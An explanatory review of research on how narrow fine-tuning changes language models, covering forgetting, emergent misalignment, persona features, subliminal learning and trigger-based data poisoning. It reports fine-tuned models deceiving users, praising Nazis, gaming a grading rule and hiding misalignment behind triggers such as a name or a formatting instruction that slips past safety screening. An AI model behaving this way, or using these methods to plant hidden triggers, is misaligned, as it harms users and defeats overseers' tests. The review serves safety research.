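Even if every answer in a narrow dataset is correct, training on it can change how a model responds to unrelated questions. The model may lose abilities, such as replying in the user's language. It may carry the style of the training answers into other subjects, as the mathematics-tuned model did when it ended ordinary responses with "####". Its dispositions, meaning what it tends to recommend or how it describes itself, may also change. Lost abilities and transferred style are common after narrow training, while harmful changes in disposition have appeared mostly after training on wrong or harmful answers.

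### Lost abilities or the wrong manner?

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the general-purpose models they came from. Eight specialized in mathematics and eight in coding. The researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. Fine-tuning improved the models' performance in their specialties but lowered their scores on general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. The table shows some of the average scores, in percent.

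| Specialty | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Coding | Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Coding | Questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Coding | Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the language of the request | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Nutrition | Recognizing that a request is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

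The nutrition models are the closest to narrow question answering, and they changed the most. One gave a carbohydrate value in reply to "Hello, world!" Without the two nutrition tests, the average drop would be about 24 points. The nutrition models seem to have copied the style of their training answers more than they lost ability. A model that was trained only on English answers and replies in English to a French request may still be able to write French.

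An ability that seems lost may only be suppressed. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) studies Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that largely stopped using software tools after heavy training on formal mathematics, including 1.8 million supervised examples. A small amount of training on tool use in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, restored its tool use in general. Such a small, narrow dataset could hardly have taught this broad ability from scratch.

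### Does broad data prevent the losses?

Mixing general demonstrations into specialized data, as developers often do, does not reliably limit forgetting. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models further supervised training on 60,000 examples, half of them legal or medical and half general. After the legal training, the Llama and Gemma models' responses were on average more than a third less verbose, and the Llama models' multilingual scores fell by up to 29.4%.

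The researchers then varied the data for the medium-sized models. Removing the general half of the legal mixture, or replacing the whole mixture with general data, helped some abilities and harmed others. The legal examples were therefore not the only cause of the forgetting. Preference training after the supervised step helped more, cutting the Llama models' loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

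These mixtures were far more varied than a few thousand questions about birthplaces. Adding broad examples might help more when the training data is as narrow as the birthplace questions, since they would at least show the model that some answers are longer than a city's name.

Tang and colleagues avoided retraining by giving the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which then wrote the final response. This kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the lost general performance, but it requires running two models for every request.

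### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers about subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Their dataset had 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. After training on this data, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts, or gave dangerous advice.

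Owain Evans, one of the researchers, describes the control datasets in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The misalignment disappeared when the answers contained secure code, and mostly disappeared when the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and it also mattered that the answers deceived the people who had asked.

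Wrong answers on many other subjects have a similar effect. OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and science. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every dataset of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

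Most answers from a misaligned model are still normal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts from outside the training subject to test models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and found that 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned. Evans notes that a model can give both good and bad answers to the same question, and that repeating the training on the same data produces different amounts of misalignment.

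The effect also varies between models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. But in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight main test questions across eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, trained on insecure code. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why the insecure code harms the user.

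Domingues and colleagues also measured eight specific kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, after training on each of 13 datasets. For each kind, they compared the rate before training, r₀, with the rate after it, r₁:

Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a Δ of 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen 3.8 27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to reduced ability. Qwen's low score may be due to its unusual architecture, because LoRA left some of the model's components unchanged. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure variation between runs.

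### A bad character or nearby questions?

The leading explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and training on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them. Evans argues that someone who sabotages code but is otherwise honest and kind would be a very strange character, rare in the pretraining text. Generally malicious characters are more common, so the model can fit the data more easily by acting like one.

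Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure each test question's distance from the training prompts. The closer a question was, the more malicious the answers were after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and malice of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models simply told to play an evil character did not show this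 pattern.

The format of the training data mattered too. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same cut misalignment by about half on average. This is good evidence against a complete change of character, but weaker evidence against the persona feature, which could be more active on some questions than others. The −0.73 may also overstate how predictable individual answers are, because it is based on averages for groups of questions and on the network layer with the strongest correlation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect varies across questions and is partly predictable from the model before fine-tuning.

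Researchers also disagree about how easily good data can reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar recovery after 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

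The theory in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) predicts that later training reverses a behavior more strongly if the model learned it from less varied data. The paper's experiments were consistent with this, which suggests that good behavior learned from a narrow dataset may also be fragile.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that might refer to owls, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student showed the same preference about 60% of the time, according to the 80,000 Hours interview.

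The effect is much stronger if the teacher and the student come from the same base model. Numbers from a GPT model did not pass the preference to a Llama model, so they probably don't encode it in a way that any model could learn. Evans's tentative explanation is that a network's preferences and its choices of numbers depend on the same weights, so changing the teacher to favor owls also slightly changes the numbers it produces. When a student with the same original weights learns to match those numbers, its weights shift in a similar direction to the teacher's.

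*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile in open models. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system message as training. With no system message, the figure was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. The effect also disappeared with full fine-tuning. Later experiments did find it in a fully fine-tuned Gemma model, but it usually faded as training continued.

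Many generated question-answer pairs come from a different model family than the model being trained. For example, GPT-4 wrote the EntiGraph text used to train Llama 3. Subliminal learning is more of a concern when a developer uses a modified copy of a model to write training data for the original.

### Clean data can hide or strengthen the effect

Mixing bad data with good data can make a model look safe on ordinary tests without removing the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But with an instruction in the system message to format answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%. With the same instruction, it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure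 code. Some misalignment also remained in code-like contexts when the model was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations.

The context that triggers misaligned answers can be an ordinary subject. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

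Clean data can even strengthen a trait that poisoned data alone barely teaches. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) gave all their poisoned examples a shared trigger, a feature that the clean examples lacked. The trigger was the name Michael in two experiments and a particular system message in the third. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B displayed each trait when the trigger was present.

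| Poisoned data | Trait | Poisoned data only | With similar clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a teacher told to answer in German | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading rule | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The traits remained rare without the trigger. Training on the poisoned number lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers, so longer training can't explain that result.

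Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned data leaves the cause of the trait ambiguous. If every number list comes with the name Michael, the model can associate the German teacher with number lists in general, which has no effect on a normal conversation. Clean number lists without the name rule this out and leave the name as the best clue. Their simple statistical model estimates the strength of the trait as

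L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents resistance to associating the trait with the task, and c represents resistance to associating it with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

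The results mostly support the idea that similarity matters. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German answers. But in the grading experiment, one general instruction set still gave a misalignment rate of 9.7%. The models had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the datasets to test for this effect, so the results don't show how often it happens by accident.

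They do show that testing one part of a dataset on its own may miss a problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) also showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### What to expect from ordinary factual pairs

Accurate answers on a narrow subject seem unlikely to cause broad misalignment. None of Wang and colleagues' correct datasets did so. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, and the average increase in bad behavior was close to zero.

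Harmless facts can still change how a model behaves if they suggest who is speaking. Evans describes a model trained on 90 personal facts that were each harmless but together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model identified itself as Hitler and expressed his political views. The outdated bird names likewise led some models to respond as if it were the 19th century. Neutral questions about many people's birthplaces give no such clue, but question-answer pairs drawn from one author or period might.

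Errors in the training data are a more likely problem. Wang and colleagues found misalignment when 25% of health answers were subtly wrong, though with code, 75% of the data had to be insecure. Their "toxic persona" feature became more active with only 5% incorrect data, a level at which their tests detected no misalignment. Those errors were deliberate, and occasional mistakes in generated question-answer pairs may have less effect.

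Training on shuffled answers is a useful comparison for testing what a model learned, but it needs care because nearly all the answers are wrong. The model might recognize false answers about real people, though it would have no way to do so for invented people it has never read about.

Nobody has measured how often fine-tuning changes a model's disposition across a representative sample of ordinary question-answer datasets. Researchers chose many of the datasets described here because they expected them to cause misalignment. Most of the experiments also started with models that were already assistants, so they provide little evidence about a base model that first learns to answer from a few thousand factual pairs. Researchers could test such a model with the standard misalignment questions and compare its answers with those of a model trained on an equally large, broad set of instructions.
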